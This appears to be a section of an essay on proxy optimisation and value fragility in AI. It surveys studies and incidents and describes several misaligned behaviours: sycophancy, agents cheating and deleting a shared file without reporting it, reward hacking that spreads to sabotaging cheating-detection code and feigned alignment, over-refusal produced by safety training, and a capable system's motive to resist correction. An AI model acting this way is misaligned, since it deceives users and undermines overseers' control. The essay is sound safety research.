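*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from how people choose proxies. The designer of a traffic system might use average speed as a proxy for short journeys, because the two go together when people drive normally. In a simulation, self-driving cars trained to raise average speed learned to block the slip roads onto a motorway. Traffic on the motorway flowed freely, but the cars behind them never got on. Human drivers almost never do this, so designers could not have predicted it from the correlation between speed and journey time in ordinary traffic.

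Their other simulations covered lockdown rules in a pandemic, with a proxy that left out political costs, and insulin doses for diabetic patients, with a proxy that put too much weight on saving money. They also trained a chatbot on a small reward model and judged it by a larger one. In every case, the proxy correlated with the true goal under ordinary behaviour, but optimising it without limits made the true result much worse than before training. Higher numbers are better in this table:

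| True result | Before training | Trained on proxy, no limit | Trained on proxy, with penalty | Trained on true goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood sugar (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Not tested |

The penalty in the fourth column discourages the system from reaching situations that were rare before training. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that it can guarantee a minimum improvement. If r is the original correlation, and gains are in standard deviations, then

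true gain ≥ [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × D)] / r,

where D, the chi-squared divergence, is large when the trained system often does things the original rarely did. Suppose r is 0.9 and the proxy rises by one standard deviation. If D is 1, the true goal must rise by at least 0.63. If D is 10, the formula gives −0.42, so the true goal may have fallen. The same correlation and the same gain on the proxy can therefore be safe or unsafe, depending on how unusual the new behaviour is.

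The usual penalty for chatbots compares individual actions instead. In the blood sugar simulation, this penalty failed to improve on the original system. Giving slightly less insulin each time counted as a small change, but over many doses it took patients far outside the healthy range.

These results show the penalties at their best, because Laidlaw and colleagues report the penalty strength that scored highest on the true goal. A developer would not be able to see that score. They also did not train a chatbot on the larger reward model, which served as the "true" goal, because they found that enough optimization could exploit it too.

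### Learning the value or the surface feature

A model can also learn the wrong goal from its data before anyone pushes hard on that goal. In the answer-length problem, quality and length rise together in the training data, so the reward model has no basis for separating the one people wanted from the other. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested which of two such correlated features language models follow.

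Each test describes a fictional user who has chosen between AI tools several times. For example, the user always chooses a tool that avoids harm and writes formally over one that is fair and writes informally. Avoiding harm is the deep value, and the formal style is a surface preference. The model then has to predict whether the user would choose a harm-avoiding tool that writes informally or a fair one that writes formally. Random guessing would match the deep value half the time.

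The nine models, from Google, OpenAI and Meta, followed the deep value in an average of 30% of tests, and every model scored below chance. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones, and seeing 40 earlier choices instead of 5 made almost no difference. Instructing the models to follow the deep value raised the average to 33%, while asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25%.

A model with a low score may not have made a mistake, because the earlier choices fit both explanations equally well, and someone might care most about formal writing. People who were told which value a user preferred predicted the user's choice 91% of the time, but the models had the harder task of working out the value. Models also did well when the researchers told them which values the options represented, so they seem to have trouble inferring the value from the choices.

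Ashkinaze and colleagues did not train any models, so their results concern how existing models interpret a few examples, not what happens under strong optimisation. The newest model they tested also dates from April 2025. The benchmark still gives a reason to doubt that a model will pick up the intended value just because that value fits all its examples.

### Flattery and cheating in released models

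In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users. OpenAI said the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw the update three days later.

OpenAI explained in May that it had added a reward based on whether users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. People usually approve of helpful answers, but they also like agreement and praise. The company thought the new reward, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check. Its standard tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases specifically measured flattery. OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but it is not proven because the update combined several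 changes.

Agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps, can also raise a score without doing what the user wanted. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a Gray Swan test in which an agent had to free up space in file storage shared by several teams. The agent increased the free space by deleting a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and it did not report the deletion.

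Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Among 20 models, the rate ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 8.0% of runs, so the rate can differ almost eightfold between models from the same company.

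Training agents to complete tasks therefore doesn't have to make them cheat often, though even a 0.8% rate would mean 8,000 cases in a million similar tasks. But the tracker compares finished models that differ in many ways, so it cannot show whether those that cheat more faced more pressure, had worse proxies or received less training against cheating.

Tests by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) are less reassuring. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five leading models in its cybersecurity tests took banned shortcuts. When asked afterwards, the models described this behaviour as wrong less than half the time. AISI treats its cheating rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed some cases.

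### When one bad habit brings others

In all these cases, a proxy diverged from the goal it stood for. Other experiments suggest that many of a language model's good and bad traits are closely linked, so that training on one changes the others.

Betley and colleagues found by accident that training a model on one narrow task can change how it behaves on unrelated ones, a result they reported in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. On a chosen set of questions unrelated to code, the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no harmful or hostile answers to these questions.

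The same insecure code did not make the model broadly hostile when the user in the examples asked for it for a security class, so the code alone was not enough to cause the change. The model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly give people unsafe code. In 2025, Turner, Soligo and colleagues found a similarly broad effect from training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice.

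*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, examined such models and found a pattern of internal activity associated with morally questionable characters in the text they had originally learned from. Strengthening this pattern made a model behave badly in many ways, and suppressing it reduced the bad behaviour. The pattern is a shared cause, like the capable state that raises both schooling and child survival. A shared cause can also work in a good direction, since training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored good behaviour.

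A model that learns to cheat on one kind of task can also start to misbehave in other ways. In late 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where those tricks worked. When it learned to cheat, it also became more willing to cooperate with malicious users and to pretend to share its developers' aims. When asked to work on code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts. Ordinary safety training fixed its behaviour in conversation, but it still often misbehaved when working as an agent.

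Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting reduced the other bad behaviour by 75–90%, although it still cheated almost all the time. As with the policies, the effect of training on traits it didn't target depended on both which score it raised and how it raised it.

Several teams have caused broad bad behaviour with narrow training, which is strong evidence for coupling in one direction. But they often tested their models with questions likely to reveal it, and most of the GPT-4o model's answers were still acceptable. Coupling also does not make a flawed proxy safe. If a reward accidentally favours cheating, links between traits can spread the damage to behaviour the reward never measured.

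### Reducing one failure at a time

If traits are linked, training a model to be less deceptive might also make it less prone to flattery. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) come close to testing this in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents invent training methods to reduce ten failures in small open models, including deception, flattery and obeying harmful requests.

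The agents usually worked on one failure at a time and tried to improve results on three to five tests for it. The researchers combined these results with a geometric mean, as UNDP does in the HDI, so a method had to improve all of them to score above zero. The best-scoring method for each failure also improved results on another test the agents had never seen.

When only one test was the target, most of the gain did not carry over to other tests of the same skill. A team of agents trained a model to ignore malicious instructions hidden in documents, and its winning method closed 70.9% of the gap to a perfect score on the target test. On two other tests, the method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the score on the other worse by 11.9%.

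Some methods also improved safety scores by making a model refuse almost everything. In one set of runs on harmful requests, the researchers used a separate check to reject methods that caused excessive refusal. The rejected methods closed 80.1% of the gap on the target test, compared with 28.6% for the accepted ones, so they would have looked the most successful without the check. The worst of them left the model answering only 6% of harmless requests.

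The researchers also ran Petri, an automated audit in which another AI model puts the trained model through difficult conversations. They had not used its results to choose the methods, so it served as an audit measure. Lower scores are safer. For hidden instructions, the untrained model scored 8.7, a mid-ranked method 2.5 and the top-ranked method 2.1. For deception, the scores were 7.5, 5.4 and 5.7. The mid-ranked methods achieved most of the improvement on Petri, and further gains on the target tests added little. Four methods for each of two failures are too few to show whether progress had stopped or only slowed.

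These experiments do not show whether reducing one failure reduces the others. When agents worked on a single failure, the general checks covered knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions, but not the other nine failures. Chen and colleagues warn that fixing one failure can worsen another, and they accounted for this when they used Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model.

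In that run, the agent had to address all ten failures together, and the researchers rejected any method that made one of them significantly worse. After about 60 hours, the best method scored 65% on the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full safety training. This time, however, the agent had been trying to raise the Petri score, so Petri was no longer an independent check. Because the researchers discarded the methods with bad side effects, the final score also does not show how often improving one trait made another worse.

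## Whether the policy record shows how fragile human values are under AI

Value fragility is the claim that strong optimisation for slightly wrong values leads to outcomes of little value. Because of it, some researchers fear that an AI system optimising hard for a nearly correct account of human values would still produce a disaster. Policies that raised one measure of welfare but damaged another seem to support the claim, while policies that improved several measures at once seem to count against it. The strength of this evidence depends on how the claim is defined.

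### What the claim says

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argued that any future not shaped by goals inherited in detail from human morality "will contain almost nothing of worth". His examples are minds that have almost all human values but lack one. A mind that never got bored might replay a single ideal experience forever. Another might want the feeling of discovery without caring whether it had discovered anything. A third might make real discoveries but place no value on conscious experience, so nobody would be there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky thought that more than one omission would be this serious, but not that every omission would be.

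These examples depend on how the parts of a good life combine. Suppose there are three parts, each scored from 0 to 1. If total value is their average, a zero on one part lowers it by at most a third of the maximum. If it is their geometric mean, as in the HDI, a zero on one part makes the total zero. Yudkowsky treats consciousness and variety as parts whose loss would bring the total to zero. That is easy to accept for consciousness, since discoveries seem worth little if nobody experiences anything, but it is less obvious for variety.

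In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith writes that readers tend to take a broader lesson from Yudkowsky, that extreme optimisation for slightly wrong goals leads to a worthless or horrible outcome. Carlsmith bases the argument for this lesson on the extremal variant of Goodhart's law. Slightly wrong values may agree well with the true ones across ordinary possibilities, but an extreme optimiser searches a far larger space, where the agreement may break down. If it breaks down completely, the outcome that scores highest on the wrong values will be no better than a random one.

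Very strict selection also did no better than chance in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's model with power-law errors. But a clinic chosen at random still treats patients, whereas a random arrangement of matter is worthless to almost everyone. Carlsmith does not consider the argument conclusive, because it leaves open when or why the agreement would break down.

Much also depends on how wrong an AI system's values are. A system whose only goal was to make paperclips would leave little of worth even if it put little effort into that goal. One with slightly odd ideas of honesty and helpfulness would mostly behave well, and its choices might become terrible only under extreme optimisation. The number of powerful systems could matter too. Several with different goals might keep one another from extremes, or they might divide up the world and each pursue its own goal to the extreme within its share.

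Carlsmith points out that the argument applies to differences between humans as well as to machines. Most moral systems agree that stealing from the poor is wrong, but a utilitarian who wants as much pleasure as possible and one who wants only to end suffering would build very different universes. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with the repetitive or simulated bliss that Yudkowsky considers worthless. If small differences in values are always disastrous under extreme optimisation, most people would find each other's ideal futures nearly worthless. One could accept that conclusion, but it is also a reason to suspect that the argument proves too much.

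### Rare large errors and widespread small ones

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) stated the claim mathematically in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. In their simplest model, people score every possible state of the world from 0 to 1. Training gives an AI system its own scores, and its developers can guarantee only that these differ from people's scores in no more than a certain share of states. The system then optimises the world, and as its power grows, the world becomes almost certain to end up in a state that the system scores highest. Cross and colleagues call the system's scores catastrophic if this drives expected human value to its minimum, however the system optimises.

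Their example is a system that controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach:

| Setting of the switches | People's score | AI system's score |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The system agrees with people about three settings out of four, but it still crashes the trains. Cross and colleagues prove that whenever people rate no state as perfect, a guarantee that allows even one error allows a catastrophic proxy. One such proxy matches people's scores for every state except the worst, which it gives a perfect score of 1. A powerful enough optimiser will then bring about the worst state.

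With only four settings, an error about one affects a quarter of the cases, and the two columns of scores have a correlation of −0.13, so anybody who checked would have seen the problem. But a junction with 20 switches would have more than a million settings, and the scores of a system that was wrong only about the worst one would correlate almost perfectly with people's. The danger from that error would depend on how strongly the system optimised. If it tried 1,000 settings at random and kept the one it scored highest, it would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing the crash, and would otherwise do well. If it compared every setting, it would certainly cause the crash.

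People who consider many states perfect can tolerate more errors. If 10 states out of 100 are perfect and people's scores take at least three different values, a catastrophic proxy has to be wrong about at least 11 states, because it must underrate all ten perfect ones and overrate a terrible one. A proxy with fewer errors might still lead to the terrible state, but it could also lead to a perfect one, so it isn't catastrophic under the strict definition. In a continuous world, Cross and colleagues find that catastrophic proxies remain possible however rarely the system's scores are guaranteed to be far from people's, because a proxy can have a very thin spike of high scores at the worst state.

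All these theorems prove that a catastrophic proxy can exist, but they leave open whether training would produce one. Cross and colleagues say their spike is not particularly natural, and they expect the most natural proxies to be well aligned when the guarantee is strict. Estimating the danger requires knowing how likely training is to produce each possible set of scores. Training seems to favour simple functions, but simplicity can be defined in many ways, and the choice of definition can make the estimated danger almost arbitrarily large or small.

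The guarantee also limits how often the system is wrong, but not how wrong it is. A limit on the size of errors would protect much better against bad outcomes. If a system never misjudges any state by more than 0.05, the state it rates highest is at most 0.1 worse than the best one, because it can overrate the former by 0.05 and underrate the latter by 0.05. Small errors everywhere therefore do little harm under strong optimisation, but one large error in the wrong place can lead to a much worse state. No developer can check every state for a large error.

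Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, try to show that disaster is the normal result rather than just a possible one. They consider a system with a fixed objective that judges only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them. Under their conditions, the objective is safe in the hands of a very capable system only if it contains at least

D / p

bits of information about what people want. Here p is the chance that a capable system could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, for whichever outcome is easiest to attain. If p is small, the objective has to identify many good outcomes, because most will turn out to be impossible. D is larger when optimising an arbitrary goal would give worse results. For a system that writes and runs software, Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes, and that the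 objective might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

The size of this requirement depends heavily on the assumptions. Suppose a score below 0.5 counts as a catastrophe, optimising an arbitrary goal would score about 0.01, and p is one in a million. D is then about 2.3 bits, so the objective needs at least 2.3 million bits, roughly the size of a small photograph file. The requirement becomes prohibitive only if p or the score from optimising an arbitrary goal is astronomically small. The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome gives no information about any other. A second version lets similar outcomes share a value but still treats each group as unrelated to the rest. Real values are more regular, since anyone who learns that people hate one famine can guess that they would hate another.

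### How good a learned model of values would have to be

Carlsmith credits the researcher Katja Grace with noticing that Yudkowsky's examples involve a rather special kind of slight difference, in which a whole value is left out. People make this sort of mistake when they write a description by hand. Someone describing a face might forget to mention nostrils, but a model that has learned from thousands of photographs will draw them and make subtler mistakes. Developers now train AI systems on human writing and judgements rather than on a written definition of the good, so the errors could be more like a slightly odd face than a face without nostrils. The future such a system built might be wonderful, even if it wasn't the best one possible.

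Yudkowsky is more pessimistic, and has suggested that even small changes to an exact definition of worthwhile happiness would quickly destroy most of the value. The comparison with faces is most convincing for typical faces. When researchers search for the image that most strongly activates part of an image-recognition network, with no other restriction, they tend to get unrecognizable noise. Reward models have the same weakness, since they can score ordinary answers accurately and still give their highest scores to bad ones. A good learned model of values is therefore much safer for choosing among familiar options than for finding the highest-scoring future.

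How serious an error is also depends on what happens after it. A company that gave a flawed model of human values to a system that searches for the highest-scoring world and then acts would be risking everything on the model's errors. It would risk less by giving the same model to an adviser whose suggestions people can reject. Fragility is a kind of sensitivity, so it can't be quantified until someone specifies the error and how the rest of the world responds to it.

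### From officials to AI systems

The policy cases show only what happens when a government attaches rewards to a single indicator. Everyone involved kept their other goals, and parents, journalists and courts could often still object.

Some measures still stopped tracking their goals. India paid women to give birth in clinics, and more babies died where clinics were short of staff. Kentucky's reading scores rose sharply on the state test and fell slightly on the national one. Officials and teachers raised the target in ways that did little for the goal or harmed it, even though they had little time, few options and laws to obey. A much stronger optimiser, searching through millions of strategies, would have more such options, including some that no official would think of. Marklund and colleagues' model fits this worry, because competent behaviour is what creates the danger in it, while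 simple or random behaviour is safe.

But a stronger optimiser would also have more good options. A government with unlimited ability could have staffed the Indian clinics, and a school that could teach any child to read in a week would have little reason to drill pupils for tests. We therefore cannot assume that a strong optimiser would do at least as much harm as a weak one did. The harm depends largely on whether the honest method also gives the highest score. If changing the test records would raise scores further, a system that optimised only for scores would change them, even if it could teach well.

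The policy proxies were also very crude. The share of births in clinics does not change when a baby dies, whereas a model trained on human judgements would at least score the death as bad. The broken correlations are good evidence about narrow indicators under modest pressure, but no government has ever optimised for a detailed and slightly wrong account of everything people value.

The policy record may even mislead us about how early the trouble would appear in AI. *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that the variants of Goodhart's law tend to emerge as optimisation gets stronger, first regressional, then causal, extremal and adversarial. The adversarial variant came early in Chicago's schools, where teachers cheated in response to fairly small incentives, because people already know how to deceive an inspector. An AI system might not manipulate its overseers until it was capable enough to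 succeed, in which case tests of weaker versions would look reassuring.

Many policies raised other goods along with the target. Bonuses for maths and language teaching in India also improved science results, and England's four-hour target for emergency departments seems to have saved lives. Some of these links should survive a much stronger optimiser. Fluent reading, for example, would still help a child learn science. Other links depended on spare capacity, such as free time in a teacher's day, which a strong optimiser would soon use up.

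The very high correlation between income and basic needs in past data may weaken if AI removes one reason for it. Governments that want output have usually needed workers who are fed, healthy and able to read. If AI systems and machines did nearly all the work, a government or company could raise output without keeping people healthy. Equatorial Guinea may be a mild example, since it has a high GDP but meets basic needs poorly, and producing oil takes few workers.

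Officials also seem to have held values that their incentives didn't reward. For example, locally promoted Chinese leaders kept their city's air quality steady after meeting their targets. The optimisers in the theorems have no such values and will sacrifice anything their scores leave out. Current language models are somewhere in between, because they have absorbed a good deal of human morality from text. The experiments on narrow training suggest that many of their traits are linked. Those links could protect values the reward ignores, but they also allowed training on insecure code to make GPT-4o hostile on unrelated questions.

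People often noticed the damage and changed course. Researchers stopped the heart rhythm drug trial when they saw the deaths, and OpenAI began to withdraw its flattering update after three days. Correction works only if someone can see the harm and has the power to stop its cause. During the Great Leap Forward, leaders punished people who reported the truth, and the famine went on for years. A capable system with a fixed goal would have a reason to resist correction, because pursuing a new goal would usually mean a lower score on the old one. Cross and colleagues share this worry about systems that maximise.

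Maier and colleagues conclude that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimisation because a loss of control would be irreversible. If AI systems instead gain influence gradually and people can keep changing them, the outcome depends more on whether people correct the systems faster than their influence grows. Marklund and colleagues' theorem covers only objectives that developers fix in advance. They think a system could do better if it asked its designers about doubtful outcomes and kept updating its objective.

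The policy record cannot show which of these futures is more likely. It also contains only failures that people survived, so it would look much the same even if a much worse kind of failure were possible.

### Bad measures and conflicting goods

The policy cases contain two problems that are easy to confuse. When test scores rise but learning does not, the test has failed to measure learning, and a better test would reveal this. When the economy grows and the air gets dirtier, both measures may be accurate. Better measurement will not remove the conflict, because people have more of one good and less of another.

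| What happened | Problem | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Scores rose much faster on state tests than on the national test | Bad measure | An audit measure |
| Autocracies reported more growth than their night-time lights suggested | Bad measure | Data that officials do not control |
| Drugs suppressed extra heartbeats and more patients died | Bad proxy for survival | Counting deaths |
| Chinese cities pursued growth and air quality suffered | Conflict between goods | A floor under air quality |
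| Indian health workers brought women to clinics and fewer children got vaccinated | Probably competition for staff time | More staff |

The Great Leap Forward involved both problems, since false harvest figures led the state to take grain that farmers needed.

Even an AI system with perfect human values would have to decide how much growth to give up for clean air, so a conflict between goods is not evidence that values are fragile. The danger is that a flawed system would strike the wrong balance, and Cross and colleagues show how bad that balance could be even if the system cared about everything people care about. In their example, a system runs a restaurant and values both the number of meals and the satisfaction of customers. Cheaper ingredients allow more meals but make customers less satisfied. Under some ways of valuing both, the highest-ranked plan is still the one that serves as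 many meals as possible and satisfies nobody.

This is another result about the worst case, and Neth's example of happiness and beauty gives a sense of how large the error has to be. Suppose a system with the same budget values both but gives too much weight to happiness:

| Weight on happiness, where 1 is correct | Happiness (x) | Beauty (y) | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
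| 2 | 3.74 | 2.74 | 6.47 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 9 | 4.17 | 1.00 | 5.17 |
| 19 or more | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

Giving happiness twice its proper weight lowers the total by less than 3%, even with unlimited optimisation. Beauty disappears only when the weight is 19 times too high. If the system ignored beauty, it would immediately reach the outcome in the last row, so including every value matters more here than getting the weights exactly right.

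In other cases, a mistaken measure does more damage. Suppose people have ten units to divide between happiness and beauty, and true value is the product of the two, so that five of each gives 25. A system that maximized their sum, with 1% extra weight on happiness, would choose ten units of happiness and no beauty, for a value of zero, mainly because it adds when it should multiply. On ordinary mixtures, the sum and the product might correlate quite well. None of the policies came close to eliminating a whole component of human life, so they cannot show which of these examples is closer to the truth.

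### Limiting how hard a system optimises

Since nobody can guarantee that a proxy is right everywhere, developers could limit how hard a system searches. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed doing this with a quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A quantilizer takes a range of actions that people trust, such as those a human would be likely to take, ranks them by the proxy, and picks one at random from, say, the top 10%. *Embedded Agency* compares this to taking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The random choice is very likely safe, but a search for the most extreme apple might find the rotten one.

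A quantilizer that chooses from the top 10% of actions makes no action more than ten times as likely as it was in the trusted range, so the expected harm is at most ten times as great. For the top 1%, the limit is 100 times. If one in a million human-like actions is disastrous, a quantilizer that uses the top 1% will cause a disaster at most once in 10,000 actions on average. That may be acceptable for a single decision, but a system that makes 10,000 decisions could cause up to one disaster on average. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games, and that their safety depends on how developers define the trusted range.

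This kind of safety reduces performance even when the proxy is sound. In the earlier example of clinics, choosing at random from the best tenth on measure A gave an average of 1.58 on measure B, and choosing from the best 1 in 1,000 gave 3.03. The loss is greater for achievements that no human has managed. If only one human-like plan in a billion would cure a certain disease, the guarantee for a quantilizer selective enough to find it would allow a billionfold increase in harm.

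Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states the guarantee more exactly. Suppose the true result is the proxy score minus some unmeasured harm, and human demonstrations do an average harm of k. A quantilizer that chooses from the top share q will then on average achieve at least

(average proxy score of the actions it chooses from) − k/q.

If k is 0.2 and the top half, tenth and hundredth have average proxy scores of 6, 8 and 9, the guaranteed results are 5.6, 6 and −11. The moderate choice, the top tenth, gives the best guarantee. The guarantee disappears if unmeasured effects can also be good without limit, because a few excellent demonstrations could then offset terrible ones in the average.

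Carey also tested quantilizers in three simple simulations, including a pinball game in which a system could score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. In all three, quantilizers did better on the true goal than systems that optimised the proxy. The most selective quantilizer also clearly beat plain imitation of humans at making a simulated robot hop, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in pinball and in a driving task. Of the three tasks, the guarantee applied only to pinball.

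Marklund and colleagues prove a more hopeful result that they call Goldilocks' Law. Given even a little information about what people want, and starting options that are not all equally good, some objective with the right amount of constraint will improve on the starting point. Like Cross and colleagues' theorems, this is only an existence result, so a developer would still have to find the right amount of constraint without being able to measure the true goal.

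Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expects that a general limit on optimisation would reduce performance too much to be worthwhile, because it restricts good plans along with bad ones. It also describes a narrower limit, in which a system is trained only on short-term results and an overseer's approval of its actions. The system then gets no reward for schemes with delayed benefits, and it performs just as well on short tasks. In experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, this prevented multi-step cheating by language models. But training cannot use later results, such as whether a pupil eventually gets a degree, unless the overseer foresees them.
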